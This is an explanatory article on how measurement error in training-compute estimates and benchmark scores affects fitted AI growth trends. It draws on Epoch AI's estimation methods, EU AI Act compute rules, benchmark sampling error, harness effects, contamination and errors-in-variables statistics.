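# Measurement error in training-compute estimates and benchmark scores, and what it does to fitted AI trends

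## True values, readings and fitted trends

Measurement error is the difference between a quantity's true value and its recorded value. Research on the pace of AI progress depends on training compute and capability, which outsiders can rarely measure exactly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Many developers keep it secret, so analysts estimate it from what they can learn about chips, training time and data. Capability is even harder to measure, because a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) reflects only a sample of what a model can do. Analysts plot these numbers against release dates, fit a line, and report a growth rate with an interval around it. Statisticians have studied how errors in the data affect such a line since the nineteenth century.

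### The compute figure for GPT-4

OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023. The commonly used figure, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of very large training runs kept by the research institute Epoch AI. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of models, uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" figure. The figure rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run, and its 90% interval extends a factor of about 31 in each direction. The low end is 7 × 10²³ FLOP, little more than twice the figure for GPT-3. The high end is 6.5 × 10²⁶, which is above the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI gives for xAI's much later Grok 4. Those extremes are hard to believe, and the list of large runs gives the same figure a milder label, "Low-precision", so the size of the error is itself a matter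 of judgement.

A chart shows an uncertain compute estimate as a dot like any other. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, including GPT-4, and found growth of 4.1 times a year, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. Extrapolating for five years at 4.6 times a year gives a result about three times as high as extrapolating at 3.7. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI has more recently estimated growth of about 5 times a year, with an interval from 4 to 6.

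### The log scale and the fitted slope

Compute grows by multiplication, so analysts work with its base-10 logarithm. On this scale, GPT-4's figure becomes 25.3, and one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Growth by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate g, in OOM per year. A slope of 0.61 means compute grows by a factor of 10^0.61, or about 4.1, each year.

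Least squares is the usual way to choose the line. Write t for a model's release date in years and w for its recorded log compute, with t̄ and w̄ for the averages over all n models. The method picks the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances from the dots as small as possible, and the slope comes out as

ĝ = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

The hat marks an estimate. A different collection of models would have given a somewhat different slope, and the standard error expresses by how much such slopes typically vary:

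SE(ĝ) = s / √Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Here s is the typical vertical distance of a dot from the line, calculated by dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 2 and taking the square root. A 90% interval extends about 1.645 standard errors to either side of ĝ. Intervals built this way should contain the true slope in nine datasets out of ten if their assumptions hold. Epoch AI instead used the bootstrap, which needs no formula. This method draws models at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, then refits the line. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes.

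Epoch's interval, from 0.57 to 0.66 OOM a year, implies a standard error of about 0.03. In Epoch's cross-validation, which tests how well the line predicts models left out of the fit, the mean squared distance from the line was 3.27. If the unit is squared OOM, which is consistent with the width of the interval, a typical dot lies 1.8 OOM from the line, a factor of more than 60. Based on these numbers, shifting GPT-4's dot by 1.5 OOM, the full half-width of the "Speculative" interval, would change the slope by roughly 0.002 OOM a year, a small fraction of the standard error. In a dataset this large, no single bad estimate changes the slope much, so any serious error in the slope must come from many errors together.

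### Two equations

Two lines of algebra are enough to keep the truth apart from the record:

xᵢ = a + g tᵢ + uᵢ

wᵢ = xᵢ + eᵢ

In the upper line, x is the true value, here the real log compute of model i. It equals a starting level a, plus growth, plus the model's departure u from the trend. The standard deviation of u is σ (sigma), the intrinsic scatter. In the lower line, w is the reading, which is the number in the database, and e is its measurement error, with standard deviation τ (tau). If the 90% interval for GPT-4 describes a normal distribution, τ for that reading is 1.5 / 1.645, or about 0.9 OOM.

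A chart shows only t and w. Most confusion about error in trends comes from failing to distinguish things that look alike on the chart.

**Measurement error and intrinsic scatter.** Epoch's notable models include both highly cited research papers and commercial products, so a small academic system and a very large one can appear in the same month with true values several OOM apart. That gap is intrinsic scatter, and more accurate records would not reduce it. If OpenAI published its training logs, the error in GPT-4's reading would disappear, but GPT-4's true distance from the trend would remain. The tutorial *Baby steps in Bayes* makes the same distinction in its simulated data, where the true outcome includes one random term and measurement noise is then added to it. When scatter and error are independent, their variances add, so readings spread around the line with variance σ² + τ². If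 all 333 readings were as imprecise as GPT-4's, error would account for about a quarter of the 3.27.

**Noise and bias.** Noise pushes readings up as often as down, whereas bias pushes them one way. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found the estimates off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low. These errors look like noise, but five of the seven estimates were too high, and seven are too few to rule out bias. The method would be biased for newer models, because developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, so a newer model's scores would suggest more compute than it used. Epoch therefore did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Cooper, Powers and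 colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, draw the same distinction in epidemiology, where noise and bias are called random and systematic error.

**Independent and shared error.** Errors in two readings are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are shared when one mistake affects several readings. For example, the start-up Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI applied that percentage to its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if the GPT-4 estimate is three times too low, this figure is too. (Epoch then recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because the model outperformed its predecessor, whose compute Inflection had reported.) The GPT-4 estimate is also used as a unit of measurement. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20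 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates how many such runs one site could complete in a month, and a threefold error in the GPT-4 estimate would change 20 to about 7 or 60.

**Classical and Berkson error.** In both types of error, the reading differs from the truth by a random amount. Classical error is independent of the truth, while Berkson error is independent of the reading. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* (Hoffmann, Laurier and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference using the radon exposure of uranium miners. If each miner carries a personal measuring device, the readings deviate at random from the true doses. This error is classical, and it makes the readings more spread out than the true doses. If the mine instead assigns one typical dose to everyone in a job category, the true doses deviate at random from the assigned dose. This is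 Berkson error, and here the true doses are more spread out than the assigned ones.

Some compute estimates also rely on assigned group values, as the miners' job categories do. Chips in a large training run reach only part of their peak speed, typically 30% to 50% according to Epoch AI. Where a developer does not report this utilisation, Epoch fills in a value typical of comparable models, such as the 30% it assumed for OpenAI's ImageGPT. Real utilisation varies around the typical value from run to run, which is Berkson error. If the typical value is itself wrong, the compute estimate for every model that received it is off by the same factor, which is a shared classical error. Hoffmann and colleagues show that the values assigned to groups of miners can carry both errors.

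Even with the same data source, the type of error depends on the direction of the calculation. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark score. One way is to regress compute on score among other models and use the prediction. *Berkson Error* (2026), a post built around simulations, explains that such a prediction has Berkson error because the part of compute the regression doesn't explain is unrelated to the predicted value. Epoch instead fits score as a function of compute, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. A score that is high by chance then pushes the reading above the true compute, whatever the true compute is, so the error is closer to the classical type.

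### Older work on error in both variables

An errors-in-variables model is a regression that treats its explanatory variable as measured with error. Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, traces early work on fitting a line when both coordinates contain error to Adcock in the late 1800s. Adcock minimised the perpendicular distances from the points to the line instead of the vertical distances. Kummel soon relaxed Adcock's assumption that both errors are equally large, and later authors, including Pearson and Wald, proposed other ways to fit the line.

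Joseph Berkson argued in *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950) that error in the explanatory variable biases the fitted line when a researcher only observes that variable. If an experimenter instead sets the variable to chosen values, and the true values miss those targets at random, least squares gives an unbiased line even though it ignores the error. This second kind of error is now called Berkson error. Fuller's *Measurement error models* (1987) is a textbook on the subject, and *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models*, by Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues, extends the treatment to curved relationships.

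Two terms from this literature matter for AI trends. The reliability ratio λ is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from variance in the true values, so a ratio of 1 means the readings have no error. Attenuation is the shrinking of a fitted slope towards zero when the explanatory variable has classical error. Gillard notes that practitioners still neglect measurement-error methods despite their age, and suggests this is because the literature is scattered, notation varies between papers, and there are many rival techniques.

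### Priors, posteriors and probabilistic programs

A more recent approach treats the true values as unknowns and infers them together with the trend, which avoids choosing among special-purpose formulas. A quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the real compute of GPT-4, is called a latent variable. The prior is a probability distribution describing how plausible each value of an unknown is before seeing the data. The likelihood is how probable the recorded data would be for each possible value of the unknowns. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is after seeing the data.

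Suppose the trend puts a model's log compute at 25.0 with a scatter σ of 0.5, and a press report suggests 26.0 with an error τ of 0.9. If both distributions are normal, the posterior mean is an average of the two numbers, each weighted by one over its variance. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 for the trend and 1/0.81 = 1.2 for the report, which gives a mean of 25.2 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The imprecise report moves the estimate about a quarter of the way from 25.0 to 26.0. If τ were 0.1, the report would move it nearly all the way.

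In a real dataset the trend is unknown too, and the estimates of the trend and of hundreds of true values depend on each other. A probabilistic program can estimate them together. The analyst describes how the data arose in a language such as Stan, PyMC or NumPyro. For a compute trend, this description consists of the two equations above plus priors for a, g and σ. Software then draws thousands of combinations of all the unknowns, each with probability proportional to how well it fits both the data and the priors. The middle 90% of the drawn values of g gives a 90% interval for the growth rate. *Measurement Error and Meta-Analysis*, a chapter in Stan's user guide, extends an ordinary regression to include measurement error by treating the true values as unknown parameters and adding one line that connects them to the readings.

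### The claim

The usual worry about noisy data in AI trends is false precision. As an argument it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The readings are noisy.
2. The analyst fits the trend as though they were exact.
3. So the reported interval is too narrow.

GPT-4's compute figure alone makes the first premise credible. The second premise describes ordinary least squares correctly, since neither the slope formula nor the standard error formula includes τ, and the fit gives a second-hand estimate the same weight as a figure from the developer.

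The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It also requires that noise missing from the analyst's model be missing from the standard error, but the s in the standard error is calculated from the scatter of the noisy readings, so it already reflects that noise. Some cases do seem to support the conclusion. *Baby steps in Bayes* simulated 300 observations in which the true effect of one variable was 0.7. An ordinary regression on the noisy readings gave 0.40 with a standard error of 0.07, more than four standard errors below the true value, while a Stan program that allowed for the noise gave 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.17. But the noise there affected the explanatory variables as well as the outcome, whereas on a compute chart the explanatory variable is a release date, which is usually public.

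## How far compute figures and benchmark scores can be from the truth

An error's effect on a fitted trend depends on its size and cause, and both vary widely even within one database. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI scaling* covers more than 3,700 models, and its compute figures can come from the developer's own paper, calculations based on the model's design, a count of chips, or test scores. Benchmark scores come from running a test, but some of their worst errors do not shrink when the test is longer.

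### Counting the operations

If a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI records that number. If not, it prefers to count the operations from the model's design and training data. For a language model, this requires knowing how many parameters the model has (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processed during training.

To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, so another four. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is

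C ≈ 6 × P × D

where D counts a token again each time the model processes it. The European Commission (2025) gives the same rule in its guidelines for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, and its examples show how much depends on D. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters processed 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but processed 36 trillion tokens, and comes out higher, at 1.3 × 10²³. A model with 2.6 billion parameters went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, about 10 trillion in all, for 1.5 × 10²³. An analyst who missed the repeats would get a figure 164 times too low, an error of 2.2 OOM.

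The rule of six is approximate even when the parameter and token counts are exact. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models build on, and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, nearly 40% more. Most of the gap comes from the 62 million parameters in the model's word tables, which the model looks up without multiplying by them. Leaving them out lowers the estimate to 6.8 × 10¹⁸. Word tables make up a much smaller share of a very large model, so the gap nearly disappears.

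Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models are more prone to error. These models send each token through only some of their parameters, so Epoch counts only the active ones. If a tenth of the parameters are active and an analyst uses the total, the estimate is ten times too high. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

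### Chips, time and utilisation

When the design or the data is secret, the hardware may not be. The estimate is then a product of four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached.

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, as its worked example. OpenAI's blog post gave the training time of one version, iGPT-L, as roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds. The V100's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second if the calculation uses 16-bit numbers, which Epoch assumed because a large company was unlikely to use anything slower in 2020. OpenAI didn't give the utilisation, so Epoch assumed 0.3:

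2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

With a utilisation of 0.5, at the top of the typical range, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². The European Commission uses 0.5 in its examples. It estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A utilisation of 0.3 would give about 4.0 × 10²³ for the same hours. Two careful analysts working from the same document can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of 1.7 just because they use different default utilisations.

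On the log scale the product becomes a sum, log C = log N + log L + log H + log U, so the errors in the four terms add. If they are independent, their variances add too. If the log of utilisation is uniformly distributed between log 0.3 and log 0.5, its standard deviation is only 0.06 OOM. Other missing details can cause larger errors. MedBERT's developers said that they trained the medical language model for a week on one V100, but not which number format they used. Epoch estimates that this could change the compute by a factor of four, or 0.6 OOM. When a developer does not name its chips, Epoch may infer them from the institution and the year, for instance by assuming that Google used the current generation of its own TPU chips.

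### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

For some models neither the design nor the hardware is public. Epoch AI then starts from models with known compute and known scores on many benchmarks, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against log compute for each benchmark. For the model in question, it finds the point on each curve that matches the model's score. It checks how well the estimates hold up when it leaves some scores out, then combines them with anything it knows about the developer's hardware. (Epoch warns against using the resulting figures to study how scores depend on compute, since they already depend on scores.)

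This method turns errors in scores into errors in compute, and the shape of the curve determines the exchange rate. Take a simple S-curve for the share of questions answered correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

Here x is log compute, m is the value of x at which the model gets half the questions right, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. The slope at any point is b p(1 − p), so a small error Δp in the score produces an error in log compute of about

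Δx ≈ Δp / (b p(1 − p))

With an illustrative value of b = 2, overstating a model's score by three points raises the compute estimate by 0.06 OOM if the score is around 50%, but by 0.32 OOM, about a factor of two, if it is around 95%. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved are therefore much less reliable for estimating those models' compute.

Epoch's seven test estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If that average is geometric and the errors are normal on the log scale, τ is roughly 0.43 OOM, and a 90% interval extends a factor of five in each direction.

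### From confidence labels to tau

Epoch AI labels its records by confidence, and each label corresponds to a 90% interval. If the errors are normally distributed, dividing the interval's half-width by 1.645 gives τ, as with GPT-4's figure.

| Label | 90% interval | Half-width (OOM) | τ (OOM) | Chance that the truth is within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | about 0.5 | 0.30 | 68% |
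| Likely | 10 times either way | 1.0 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | about 1.5 | 0.91 | 26% |

These values are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Under Epoch's rules, a figure is labelled Confident whether the developer reported it directly or Epoch had to guess the utilisation. The guess adds error, but both kinds of figure get the same τ of 0.30, which is probably too large for many Confident records. A single label also covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and it reflects whichever is least certain. If a developer published its compute but Epoch had to guess the dataset size, a nearly exact compute figure could be labelled Speculative.

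The normal distribution is also assumed for convenience. The possible error in MedBERT's compute estimate takes roughly one of two values, depending on the number format, so a bell curve describes it poorly. The shape of the error distribution matters less than its variance for a trend fitted to hundreds of models, but it can matter a lot for a single model near a legal threshold.

### What counts as training compute

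Measuring the error in a compute figure requires agreement on what the figure should count. Epoch AI counts pretraining, the long first phase of training, together with the training of any existing model that the developer built on. It records later fine-tuning separately. The European Commission asks for a broader total when it assesses whether a model poses systemic risk under the AI Act. That total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

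Synthetic data can open a large gap between the two totals. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and says that all 100 count. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the generating model is as large as the model in training, each token that the developer keeps takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. The broad total is then 26 operations per parameter and the narrow total is six, a ratio of 4.3. This exceeds the factor of three that a Confident label allows, even though both totals are correct.

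The unit of compute also varies between sources. Some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas chip makers usually count two. Epoch converts all figures to the two-operation convention. An analyst who missed the difference would be off by a factor of two for every model whose developer used the other convention.

### Shared assumptions and falling disclosure

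A convention of this kind affects all of a developer's models, as does a wrong guess about its chips. Other assumptions affect models from many developers. For example, Epoch assumes 32-bit numbers for most models from before 2019 when their developers don't give the format. If that assumption or the figure assumed for typical utilisation is wrong on average, it shifts the estimates for a whole generation of models in the same direction.

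The S-curves are another source of shared error, because a mistake in a curve affects the estimate for every model that Epoch places on it. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch fitted the curves only to models that turned compute into capability about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more so. This reduces the bias from mixing old and new training methods, but makes all the estimates depend on the same few models.

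OpenAI published ImageGPT's chip-days in 2020 but nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Two models from one company are weak evidence that developers in general have become more secretive, and plenty of small models still come with full details. The Commission could estimate compute for eight models of roughly one billion parameters, using token counts or the chip-hours on their model cards. Counting the share of Confident records among each year's models, separately for large and small ones, would be a proper test. If secrecy has grown mainly at the frontier, then τ is largest for the newest and biggest models, and a single τ for the whole chart would be wrong.

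### The 30% allowance in EU guidelines

Developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders do, and the European Commission expects more accuracy from them. They may use any method if, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. They should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The allowance runs from 0.15 OOM below the reported figure to 0.11 OOM above it. The Commission does not say how often the true figure should fall within this range. If it meant a 90% interval, τ would be about 0.08 OOM, little more than a quarter of the value for a Confident record.

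An outsider would struggle to meet this standard from a developer's public documents. If the model with 370,000 chip-hours ran at a utilisation of 0.3, its true compute is 40% below the Commission's example figure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but they guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

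The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. With the 30% allowance, if a reported figure is between 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on either side of that threshold. The public estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, well above that range, but if its error has a τ of 0.91 OOM, the chance that GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ is about 64%. More accurate reports to the Commission may not improve public databases, because the Commission has promised to protect the confidential business information it receives.

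### Sampling error in a benchmark score

Suppose that a model would answer a share p of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and that a benchmark contains n of them chosen at random. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in n tosses of a coin, and the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 50-question benchmark has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, and nine scores in ten will fall between about 38% and 62%. With ten times as many questions, the standard error is only about three times smaller, at 2.2 points, and the range is 46% to 54%.

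Adding questions also costs money. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES* that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they worry about safety rules that take effect at a fixed score. With a threshold of 25%, such a rule would treat a model at 24.9% as harmless and one at 25.1% as dangerous. On a test of 500 questions, that 0.2-point gap is a single question, and the standard error is 1.9 points.

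The textbook interval is also unreliable near the ends of the scale. A model that solves 42 of 43 problems scores 97.7%, and adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit above 101%. If it solves all 43, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a posterior instead. Starting from a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, 42 out of 43 gives a 90% interval from about 90% to 99%. The textbook formula puts the lower limit at 94%.

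### Questions that resemble each other

The binomial formula treats every question as independent evidence. But many benchmarks include several questions about the same text or topic, and one misreading may cause a model to get them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors for such tests, which social scientists had long used for surveys of households or schools.

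If each group has m questions, and the correlation between the results of two questions in a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a benchmark has 500 questions in groups of ten, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the score is 3.7 times as large as it would be with unrelated questions. At a score of 50%, this raises the standard error from 2.2 points to 4.3, the same as on a test of about 135 unrelated questions.

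Luettgau and colleagues consider error bars of this kind a good start but not enough, because the usual formulas assume large samples and roughly normal data. They prefer a model with several levels, which groups repeated attempts by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain. They argue that ignoring these levels leads analysts to overstate differences between models and draw overconfident conclusions. Their approach requires more assumptions and more checking than a single formula, and is useful mainly when data is scarce, with fewer than 20 results in some groups.

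### Running the same test twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score on the same questions. Write π for the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. The binomial variance per question then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of π(1 − π) + variance of π

Only the average of π(1 − π) comes from randomness in the answers. The variance of π comes from the choice of questions, since some are easier for the model than others.

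If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 15 problems on a maths test and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 15, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. The choice of problems adds a second source of error, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The variances add, which gives the 9.1-point standard deviation of the binomial formula. Averaging 80 runs reduces the 5.5 points to 0.6 but leaves the 7.3 unchanged. Only the variation between runs matters for a claim that model A beats model B on these 30 problems, while a claim about competition maths in general is subject to both sources of error. Models that take the same test share some of the error from the choice of problems, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores.

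Hariri and colleagues measured how many runs it takes for a ranking of models to stabilize. They ran eleven models 80 times each on four sets of competition problems, then resampled the runs to find how many it took for the ranking to match the 80-run ranking and stay there. Ranking by average score took about 44 runs on HMMT'25 and 27 on BrUMO'25. Ranking by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, took about 70 and 49 runs on those sets, and often did not stabilize at all on the two AIME sets.

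Matching all eleven places exactly is a demanding target, so those numbers are less alarming than they sound for anyone who relies on a single run. Two nearly equal models can keep swapping places even when every score is already accurate to a point or two. Hariri and colleagues also suggest declaring no winner while two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious, because when two equally wide 90% intervals just touch, the higher-scoring model is already about 99% likely to be the better one.

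### Errors that more questions do not cure

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions, and determines what information the model keeps from earlier steps. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The 37-point gap is far larger than sampling error could explain.

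Both scores were measured correctly. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. Only the higher score supports OpenAI's claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. That score is also defensible, because customers with the memory features will get the performance those features provide, and a neutral harness may hide what a model can do. A trend, however, has to use the same harness for every model, because a line from one model's standard score to another's custom-harness score measures the change in harness as well as the change in model.

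Broken questions put a different limit on accuracy. Suppose that a share b of the questions are faulty and that a model gets credit on those at a rate q, whatever its skill. Its expected score is

(1 − b)p + bq

and n does not appear. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs, where automatic tests check each repair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. A model that could really fix half the bugs would lose eight points, and one that could fix 90% would lose about 15, so the error grows as models improve.

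Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The correction makes old and new scores hard to compare exactly, but it can't account for the rise in scores. The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Even if 42% of the original problems in that tier had been impossible to get credit for, excluding them would only raise the 5% to about 9%.

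Contamination raises scores when a model has seen the test questions in training and memorized the answers. If a model has memorized a share c of the questions and would otherwise answer a share p correctly, its expected score is p + c(1 − p). For example, if p is 60% and c is 10%, the expected score is 64%. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that would reject any other correct fix. Public questions have had more time to enter the training data of newer models, so contamination can make progress look faster than it is.

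Developers also choose which scores to publish. If a developer tries five equally good settings, with independent errors, and reports the highest score, that score will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high. At a true score of 50%, this adds 2.6 points on a 500-question test and 8.2 points on a 50-question test. A longer test reduces this error, but it doesn't correct for a developer leaving out benchmarks on which its model did badly, or comparing its own best harness with a rival's ordinary one.

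Several of these errors depend on the model's true ability, its date or its developer, so they are neither classical nor Berkson and appear as "Neither" in the table. Sampling error is listed as classical because it averages to zero around the true score, although its size varies with that score.

| Source of error | Independent or shared | Classical or Berkson |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | | |
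| Rounded or second-hand figures for chips and training time | Independent, unless analysts derive one model's figure from another's | Classical |
| A model's real utilisation differs from the typical value | Independent | Berkson |
| The typical utilisation is itself wrong | Shared by all models that received it | Classical |
| A model's chips or number format differ from those usual for its developer and year | Independent | Berkson |
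| Chance errors in scores used to infer compute | Independent | Close to classical |
| A wrong curve of score against compute | Shared by all models placed on it | Neither; can grow with release date |
| Different definitions of training compute | Shared by models with the same definition | Neither |
| **Benchmark scores** | | |
| Variation between runs | Independent | Classical |
| Choice of questions, including similar ones | Partly shared by models that take the same test | Classical |
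| Harness | Shared by models on the same harness, though the effect differs between them | Neither |
| Broken questions | Shared by models that take the same test | Neither; usually lowers strong models' scores more |
| Contamination | Shared by models trained after the questions became public | Neither; raises scores |
| Developers' choice of scores | Shared by a developer's models | Neither; raises scores |

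## Error in the quantity whose trend is fitted

On a chart of training compute against release date, nearly all the measurement error is in the compute estimates, which can easily be wrong by 0.3 to 0.9 orders of magnitude (OOM), depending on their confidence label. This makes the chart the simplest place to test whether ignoring measurement error makes a trend look too precise. It does when the errors grow or shrink with release date, and for some errors that models share, but not when the errors are independent from one model to the next.

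### Why the standard error already contains independent error

Putting the two equations for truth and reading together gives

wᵢ = a + g tᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Substituting this into the least-squares formula for the slope removes the starting level a and leaves

ĝ = g + Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(uᵢ + eᵢ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

The estimated slope is the true slope plus a weighted sum of the departures u and the errors e, with positive weights for late models and negative weights for early ones. If the errors average zero at every release date, their weighted sum also averages zero, so error in the compute figures makes the estimated slope noisier but does not bias it.

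The size of that noise follows from adding variances. When departures and errors are all independent, model i contributes (tᵢ − t̄)²(σ² + τ²) to the variance of the sum, and the standard deviation of the slope is

SD(ĝ) = √(σ² + τ²) / √Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

The ordinary standard error has the same denominator, with s in the numerator. Analysts calculate s from the distances between the readings and the line. Those distances include both u and e, so s² estimates σ² + τ², and the ordinary standard error is correct even if the analyst makes no adjustment for measurement error.

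Suppose that 20 frontier models appear at even intervals over five years, with a true growth rate of 0.65 OOM a year, a scatter σ of 0.4 and an error τ of 0.3. The standard deviation of the readings around the line is then √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, and the root of the summed squared date deviations is 6.79 years, so the standard error is 0.5 / 6.79 = 0.074 OOM a year. An estimate of exactly 0.65 has a 90% interval from 0.53 to 0.77, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 to 5.9 a year. With only 20 models, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain, so a careful analyst would use 1.73 standard errors instead of 1.645, which gives factors from 3.3 to 6.0. With perfect records, the standard error would be 0.059 and the interval, again using 1.645, would run from 3.6 to 5.6. Measurement error therefore makes the trend less precise, and the reported interval widens by the right amount to reflect that.

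Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024 for models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, with a 90% interval from 4.9 to 5.7. In cross-validation, the mean squared distance from the fitted line was 0.74. If the error in every estimate had a standard deviation (τ) of 0.61, the value for a "Likely" label, it would account for half of that squared distance. Replacing every estimate with the exact figure would then narrow the interval only to about 5.0 to 5.6.

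Adding years of data makes the fitted growth rate much more precise than improving the records does. If models are released at a constant rate, doubling the length of the window makes the standard error nearly three times smaller, because there are more models and they are spread over a longer period. Epoch AI's fit to all notable models since 2010 gave an interval of 3.7 to 4.6 times a year, but its fit to those released after February 2022 estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

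### Forecasts that are too wide

A forecast of the next model's compute depends on the scatter around the line as well as the slope. The usual prediction formula estimates this scatter with s, which is 0.5 in the example with 20 models. The true values scatter by only 0.4, and the rest of s comes from errors in the records. If the position of the line were known exactly, the usual 90% forecast would extend a factor of 6.6 in each direction, although a factor of 4.5 would be enough. For a model released a quarter of a year after the last one, uncertainty about the line raises the standard deviations from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.46. Ignoring measurement error therefore makes the forecast range too wide, unless the aim is to predict the figure that a database will record, errors included.

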